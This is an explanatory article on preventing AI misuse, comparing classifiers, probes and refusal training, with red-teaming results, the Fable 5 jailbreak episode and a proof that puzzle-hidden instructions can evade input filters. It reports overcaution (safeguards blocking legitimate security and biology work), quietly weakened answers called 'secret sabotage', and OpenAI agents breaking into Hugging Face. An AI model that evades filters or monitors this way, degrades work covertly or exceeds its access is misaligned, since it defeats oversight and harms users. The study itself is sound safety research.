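# External safeguards or model-level alignment: the debate over how to prevent AI misuse

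## Where safeguards against misuse can be placed

Misuse of AI means a person deliberately using an AI model to cause harm. To prevent it, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called model-level alignment. They also surround the model with external safeguards, which are components that block or detect such requests. Model-level alignment changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt, while external safeguards leave them unchanged.

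Some misuse has already happened. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists lone actors who planned mass shootings and bombings with models' help, terrorist groups that used models in combat and day-to-day operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Developers' strictest safeguards target even worse misuse, especially biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

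A model can also do harm without anyone asking it to, for example by deceiving the person it works for. Researchers call this misalignment. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on developers' safety policies, the companies prepare for three separate risks: misuse through a hosted service, misalignment, and theft of the weights. Misuse and misalignment can overlap. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed Claude Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, it counted cooperating with a user's misuse as one form, so a model that helps a poisoner is both misused and, by that measure, misaligned.

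### The path of a dangerous request

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer controls everything around it. If a user asks such a model for help producing a dangerous pathogen, the request can encounter safeguards at five points, only one of which is in the model's weights.

A developer can screen users before they type anything by verifying their identities, banning people it has caught misusing its models, or limiting a model to approved customers. For example, Anthropic released the same weights in two configurations. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

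The next safeguard is input screening, which is also outside the model's weights. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, scores the prompt for signs of harm. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and copying the model's abilities into another model. Fable 5 roughly matches Mythos 5 on tests, but where the classifiers trigger, its performance drops to about the level of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

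A harmful prompt that passes the input filter reaches the model, where the safeguard is in the weights. Training has made the model likely to refuse such requests.

External safeguards can also stop an answer after the model has started producing it. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes two such mechanisms in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One uses classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the output pauses until a separate check clears or blocks it. Classifiers of this type that need very little compute are called probes. The other mechanism uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model to compare the response with OpenAI's policy.

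The last place for safeguards is after the conversation. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across many conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that human reviewers work alongside such systems. The company may suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. Later review cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but it can interrupt a project that needs many answers, and OpenAI assumes in its threat modelling that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps.

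A broader map comes from GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues published in August 2026. They divide current practice into three levels:

- At the model level, developers filter the data before training and shape the model's behaviour afterwards. Trained refusal belongs here.
- At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. This takes in the account check, both screens and later review.
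- At the governance level, they evaluate a model before deployment. No user's request ever meets this measure, but its results inform whether the developer releases the model, on what conditions, and with which safeguards.

### How developers train refusals and classifiers

A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The resulting model has broad abilities but no tendency to refuse requests. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the usual ways of training a model to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests and the replies it wants, including refusals, and adjusts the model's weights until the model imitates those replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and an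 algorithm adjusts the weights to favor the kind they prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system compares the answers using a written set of principles. Developers generally combine these methods.

All of these methods change the model's behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in place, which creates two weaknesses. A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, can still draw the knowledge out. Someone who can retrain the model can also undo its refusals quickly, sometimes with a few dozen harmful examples, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Developers patch jailbreaks as they find them, but too much patching makes a model start to refuse ordinary medical questions.

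Training a classifier is a narrower task, in which the developer gathers texts labeled harmful or harmless and adjusts a model until its scores match the labels. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a misinformation detector trained on reliable articles and unreliable material. Training examples can be synthetic. Anthropic generates them for its own classifiers from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Some classifiers are language models with billions of parameters. Google's ShieldGemma family ranges from 2 to 27 billion, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. A developer can also skip the training and instruct a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful, which is easier to set up but usually costs more to run.

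The classifier typically outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the service blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that it blocks a thousand of them.

### Updates, context and the off switch

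| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it can take into account | What an update takes | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Outside the weights | Identity, stated purpose, past conduct | A change of policy | Whoever runs the service |
| Input or output classifier | Outside the weights | The prompt, the answer, and earlier turns if the developer supplies them | New instructions, a new threshold, or retraining of the classifier | Whoever runs the service |
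| Probe | Outside the weights, reading the model's internals | The model's activations | Retraining for each model version, often quick | Whoever runs the model |
| Trained refusal | In the weights | The conversation in front of the model | Further training of the model itself | Anyone who can retrain the weights |
| Later review | Outside the weights | Records from many conversations | New rules or guidance for reviewers | Whoever runs the service |

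Ease of updating matters because developers keep changing what they block. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept blocking most of what Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, but began to allow finding vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders do every day.

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same question about a pathogen, so a safeguard may need context beyond the wording to tell them apart. Removing the knowledge from the model's weights removes it for both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes this objection to unlearning, the attempt to delete specific knowledge from a trained model, and argues that even a robust version could not take context into account. An account check can, if the developer has verified who is asking. However, the safeguards that use the most context also reduce privacy, because they keep records of people.

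A company that runs an external safeguard can easily turn it off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled its biological content filters so that outside testers could measure what the underlying model could do. Trained refusal takes more work to remove, but a developer can also choose to remove it. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and made restricted access the model's primary safeguard.

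Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which makes both kinds of safeguard easier to remove. Users can run the model without the developer's classifier. The model's refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them with further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Measures that straddle the line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, also distinguishes safeguards that form part of the model's parameters from those that monitor and control the system during deployment. Two measures are hard to place in either category.

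A probe reads the model's internal activations, so it depends on the weights far more closely than a text classifier does. It still counts as an external safeguard because removing it does not change how the model itself responds. An attacker who obtains only the weights can therefore run the model without the probe.

In pretraining data filtering, developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This affects the weights more deeply than refusal training does, but it doesn't teach the model which requests to decline. A filtered model fails to help with a pathogen because it lacks the knowledge, so a user who supplies the missing material in the prompt may still get help. The Forum therefore classifies filtering under limits on capability and refusal training under behaviour. GovAI puts both at the model level, so its model-level category covers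 more than alignment.

### The Swiss-cheese model

Developers who combine these measures call the strategy defense in depth. They arrange several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them. The usual picture is a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier, the holes are its weaknesses, and harm gets through where the holes line up.

The Swiss cheese model comes from the study of industrial accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to the British psychologist James Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who sketched a first version in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, modeled on the layered defenses of nuclear plants, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. The familiar version appeared in *Human error* (Reason, 2000),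 published in the *British Medical Journal*. Reason wanted to shift attention from the nurse or pilot who makes a mistake to the conditions they work in.

AI researchers adopted the Swiss-cheese image about two decades later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) included a Swiss-cheese diagram of machine-learning safety research. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the slices are mostly organisational and include safety culture, information security and transparency. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", and the 2026 edition includes a Swiss-cheese diagram and compares such layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing.

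The benefit of layering safeguards depends largely on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.01. Three techniques that fail independently would all fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three fail on exactly the same inputs, the probability stays at one in a hundred, and the extra layers add nothing. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote among the critics of Reason's model, objected that it assumes independence.

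In the original Swiss cheese model, as Perneger (2005) explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and the focus is on chance "as opposed to deliberate action". Misuse brings a further difficulty because attackers act deliberately. They can look for a hole, try again after a failure, and keep whatever works. An update on safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around 50% when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail against repeated ones.

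Perneger asked 85 health-care professionals who knew the Swiss cheese model well how a system could be made safer according to the model. Seventy-six chose plugging a hole and only 27 chose adding a slice, though both answers are consistent with the model. AI developers face the same two options when they decide between more refusal training and another classifier.

### Three positions

Supporters of layered defense hold that trained refusal and external safeguards can each stop misuse that the other misses. Large developers that host their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, follow this approach, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) presents a bolder version, in which external safeguards are hardened defenses built "on top of an unsafe model". On that view, the outer layers can make up for alignment that the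 model lacks.

Others hold that safety must be built into the model, because external safeguards no longer apply once someone runs the weights elsewhere. This position draws on research on data filtering and on tamper resistance (how well a safeguard built into the weights survives further training meant to remove it).

Sceptics of both external safeguards and model-level alignment doubt that any safeguard on a model will hold permanently. Attackers may find a new jailbreak, steal the weights, retrain an open model or, as FAR.AI warns, look for a less protected one. These sceptics would put more effort into defenses outside AI systems, which Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats as a complement to technical safeguards. The three camps disagree about whether an external safeguard complements an aligned model, can substitute for one, or gives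 false comfort about a model that is still dangerous.

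## The case for adding classifiers to a trained model

Anthropic's argument for classifiers starts from how often trained refusal fails. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model with ordinary refusal training. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time, and adding classifiers cut that to under 5%. Anthropic's later summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the reduced rate as 4.4%.

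Sharma and colleagues cared most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and cannot recognise a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use. They illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are probably less independent than this calculation assumes, since a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next.

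### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers in each category, and the researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and generating attacks automatically. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers.

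The 2025 evidence comes from two versions of this system. The stricter one was tested by human red teamers, who are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody had submitted a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to deploy.

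The 4.4% figure comes from a more practical version, which required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This version was tested on 5,681 automated attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The paper therefore shows that one version withstood human attackers and that another was practical to run, but it does not show both for the same version. Anthropic later acknowledged in a summary that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

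### How failures multiply

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model fails to refuse and the classifier fails to block. The probability of that is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(classifier fails, given that the model failed)

Suppose that jailbreaks beat the model 10% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of harmful exchanges overall. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. But the attacks that beat the model may also be the ones the classifier tends to miss. If it misses half of them, the combined rate is 10% × 50%, or 5%, so the classifier only halves the risk. Such overlap was plausible in the 2025 red-teaming exercise, because Anthropic had built those classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded.

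The right number to multiply by is therefore the classifiers' miss rate on attacks that beat the trained model, not their overall miss rate. In the automated test, that rate was about 5% (4.4 divided by 86). This figure already includes the effect of any correlation between the model's failures and the classifiers' failures. However, it applies only to one collection of attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, and a persistent attacker could do considerably better.

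Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the human red teaming. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training, 14% against a model with it, 2% once an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusal training stopped only one in eight of the attacks that worked without it, while the input classifier stopped six in seven of the rest. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of refusal training, because the red teamers wrote these prompts to get past a complete system and had already discarded many requests that the model would have refused.

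Nor does an attacker have to beat every layer at once, and researchers have defeated layered pipelines stage by stage.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked Anthropic's first-generation design again and found that much of its weakness came from judging prompts and answers separately. Four jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to develop, got the guarded model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Some attacks also made the model less competent. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduced competence less.

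The replacement, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, handles an exchange in four steps:

1. While the model produces its answer, a probe reads the model's activations and scores the exchange. The probe screens all traffic.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. About 94.5% of traffic goes no further.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together.
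4. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag only triggers a second check. It also adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

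The probe also makes the layers less likely to miss the same attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less compute. Because the probe reads the model's own computation, it may also help answer the theoretical objection that a filter weaker than the model can miss things the model understands.

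Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost relative to first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
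| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, and the drop in cost is the best supported of these results. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards partway through the series of tests.

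No red teamer in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final design or for the third design in the table. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that a design can resist well-resourced attackers.

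Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the paper's figure is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, harmful or not. Most of those flags are probably false alarms, since real weapons requests are rare. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The overall rate also doesn't show which users get blocked. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and the 2025 classifiers had produced more false positives on chemistry questions.

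All these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, a subject that few users ask about in dangerous detail. Cybersecurity is harder because ambiguous requests are routine there.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic applied the layered approach to cybersecurity when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models share the same weights, so Anthropic relied on Fable 5's additional safeguards to keep Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It combined refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns, which it called defense in depth.

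The classifiers blocked clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the classifiers would reach only those. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would block more legitimate work.

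Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

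Anthropic complied but objected. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, developers could release almost no new models. It added that no provider can currently offer perfect resistance to jailbreaks and that it expected someone to find universal ones eventually. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts outside the company had also urged the government to lift the ban.

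Anthropic then tested how much capability the jailbreak had exposed. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. If that is right, the margin worked as intended. Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in the result, although it worked on the review with the government and Amazon.

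The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which by its own measurements blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure return to Mythos 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

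The repair took less than three weeks and did not change the main model. Supporters say this is the practical advantage of external safeguards. But a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts using one known technique may do much worse against the next. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no complete universal jailbreak.

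### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no shared standard for deciding whether the Amazon finding justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many distinct offensive tasks it works for.
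- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else can obtain the technique.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if other models can do the same work. That criterion makes sense for judging how much danger a single jailbreak adds. But as freely available models improve, the same jailbreak scores lower, even though an attacker could do just as much harm with it. A developer could then treat a serious weakness as minor because its competitors share it.

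### Who bears the cost of false positives

Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists more than programmers. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the less capable model by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms and lab results, but the classifier still blocks queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

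Some AI developers complained instead that Anthropic had restricted them without telling them. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) describes safeguards that reduced the model's abilities for people working on training pipelines or chip designs for advanced language models. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. A legitimate user may rely on a quietly weakened answer, whereas a visible block would at least let them go elsewhere.

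One objection is that safeguards hold back defenders more than attackers. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found a simple flaw before the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it. The engineer points out that criminals can use such models without asking anyone.

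This is one person's experience, so it does not show how often defenders give up. The argument is strongest for requests inside the safety margin, which weaker models can often handle. Blocking those requests slows defenders down without hindering attackers much. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the most capable models have, because an attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses them. Anthropic is betting that the wide margin protects those abilities well enough to justify the frustration, but it has published no estimate of how much serious misuse the margin prevents.

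### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also calls its approach defense in depth. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, describes a combination of model alignment, monitoring, safeguards that block outputs, and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment). The layers cover research, employee use, and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

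In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The company now monitors most internal and external use, and outside parties test its most capable models' protections against misuse. Much of this concerns what models do on their own.

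OpenAI's response to suspected misuse resembles Anthropic's. In December 2025, OpenAI said it might block an output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, SC Media reported. But Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first filter screens for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's screens for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter sends a student's biology homework for a second check along with a weapons request. This uses more computation but doesn't necessarily block the student.

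OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices about when to release models. OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that it knew were too broad, then narrowed them.

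## The case that safety must lie inside the model

A classifier can block a request for help making a weapon, but it doesn't change the model's ability to answer. Anyone who gets past the classifier, or runs the model without it, faces only the model's own refusals. Critics of external safeguards therefore consider them superficial. They want protection built into the weights, so that the model either keeps refusing under attack or lacks dangerous knowledge.

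### A proof that some models cannot be filtered

The main theoretical support for this view is *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which considers an untrusted model with a filter on its input. The filter's designers can query the model while training the filter, but in use the filter sees only the prompt. The filter runs much faster than the model. It must accept nearly all harmless prompts, because otherwise it could block every harmful prompt by blocking everything.

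The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from 1996. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a fixed amount of computation, *t*. In the original version, the solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to N. Ball and colleagues assume that such puzzles exist and that they can look like random bits to anyone who computes for much less than *t*. Cryptographers consider this plausible but have not proved it.

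The argument then has four steps:

1. A simple language model writes harmless prompts. It chooses words partly at random, so a string of random bits determines which prompt it writes, and someone who knows the model can work back from the prompt to the bits.
2. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random bits. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless one.
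3. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. A filter that runs for much less than *t* cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. If it could, it could also tell puzzles from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

A filter that accepts 99% of harmless prompts therefore also accepts about 99% of the attacker's. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since it blocks both kinds at the same rate. Letting the filter rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also fails if the hidden message can survive the permitted edits.

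An output filter has an advantage over a prompt filter because it sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters, in which they define harm by an answer's long-term consequences, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. They construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter computes for longer than the model. Their informal example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

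They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. That matters for weapons, because a novice needs instructions clear enough to follow, and a filter can check those same instructions. The result applies more to answers that even an expert would struggle to recognise as dangerous, such as an unfamiliar biological design.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem proves that unfilterable models exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it looks for hidden puzzles and follows whatever instructions it finds. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case.

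The existence of such a model matters more for a regulator than for a developer. A regulator who wants one filter for every company's model, without access to any of their weights, needs a guarantee that covers all models, and the theorem rules that out. A developer only needs a filter for its own model. It can study that model, train it not to obey hidden instructions, and update the filter when an attack succeeds. These measures don't guarantee that the filter will work, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

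The proof also does not cover probes. The filters in the theorem have no access to the model's internals, whereas a probe reads the activations the model has already computed. If the model has solved the puzzle, the harmful instruction may be detectable in those activations, though whether a given probe would detect it is an empirical question. The theorem therefore counts against filters that use little compute and read only text, not against all external safeguards.

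The proof also does not show that refusal training works. A model that can unlock a hidden instruction has the computing power to judge it, but it might still comply. The theorem supports the more modest claim that reliable judgment may need either about as much computation as the model uses or access to the model's internals. A developer could supply that computation by having an equally capable model review risky exchanges. Ball and colleagues object that if an equally capable and trustworthy reviewer exists, the developer has little reason to use the untrusted model.

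*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is more cautiously worded than the earlier one. Its title and abstract no longer claim that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. The abstract now ties the result on input filters to a gap in computing power between filter and model, and the introduction limits the failure of external mechanisms to "the worst case". The paper also describes filters as complementary to alignment, but it still concludes that safety cannot come from filters outside the model's internals, and it adds that government auditors should have access to those internals.

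In a small experiment, also in the 2026 paper, Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two openly available filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, to models that would answer harmful questions. About 34% of the prompts passed Llama Guard and 79% passed ShieldGemma. When the researchers made the prompts take more work to interpret, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, while ShieldGemma's rate rose by at most about 12 percentage points.

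These failures only partly illustrate the theorem. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, and two of the three models it guarded had 3 billion and 7 billion, so the filter was not a weaker system than those two. Its training probably caused it to miss many of the plain prompts, and better training could fix that.

### Commercial filters against general models

BELLS, a benchmark by the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, compares specialised filters with general language models that are asked whether a prompt is harmful. It contains 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised variants from three families of jailbreak. Half of the overall score is for avoiding false positives on harmless direct prompts, a quarter is for detecting direct harmful prompts, and a quarter is for detecting disguised harmful prompts.

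In CeSIA's tests in early 2025, the general models beat all five specialised products that went through the full benchmark. Two of the products detected none of the direct prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. Some reacted more to the style of a jailbreak than to its content, and flagged a request for a hot-chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template. The comparison is partly unfair because some of the products were designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful subjects. CeSIA also had no access to the private classifiers that large developers run, including Anthropic's.

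The result fits the idea behind Ball and colleagues' proof, that recognising misuse takes general ability. But it also exposes a weakness in model-level alignment. CeSIA asked models to classify prompts and separately asked them to respond, and the classifications often didn't match the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large on more than half. In some cases the model refused a harmless prompt, but in others it answered a request that it could identify as harmful. A second, external call asking the same model to classify the prompt could have caught those harmful requests.

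### When the choice of model matters more than the filter

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, compares the two kinds of protection more directly. It tested six open-weight models on a local workstation with six defenses that act on the input. The audit used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and collected 13,800 records. The prompts were fluent, ordinary-looking text, whereas most of the defenses had mainly been tested against statistically unusual strings.

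| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defense | Range across five single-turn defenses | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded, with a conversation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0–1% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0–5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0–11% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11–38% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 28–62.5% | 59.9% |

With single prompts, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense. Four models refused every prompt without any defense, while no defense lowered the average attack success rate by more than 2.7 percentage points from 13.3%. In 11 of the 30 model-defense pairings, the defense made the model less safe. An operator choosing a model for a local server would gain more safety by switching from Granite to OLMo than by adding any of these defenses to Granite.

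The multi-turn results complicate that advice. When Pratap and colleagues spread a harmful goal over four turns, the four models with perfect single-turn records failed between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which had tied for the safest model, became the least safe. A perfect score on one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that refusal training will generalise to another. The conversation monitor ran throughout these attacks but flagged only about 12% of the successful ones.

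The audit has limits that favour the model-level side. It excluded output classifiers, so it did not test anything like Anthropic's system. It also did not generally measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. A small Llama Guard model judged whether most attacks had succeeded, and people checked only a subset of its labels. The attackers did not adapt their prompts to the defenses, so a determined attacker might have done better against both.

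### Open-weight models

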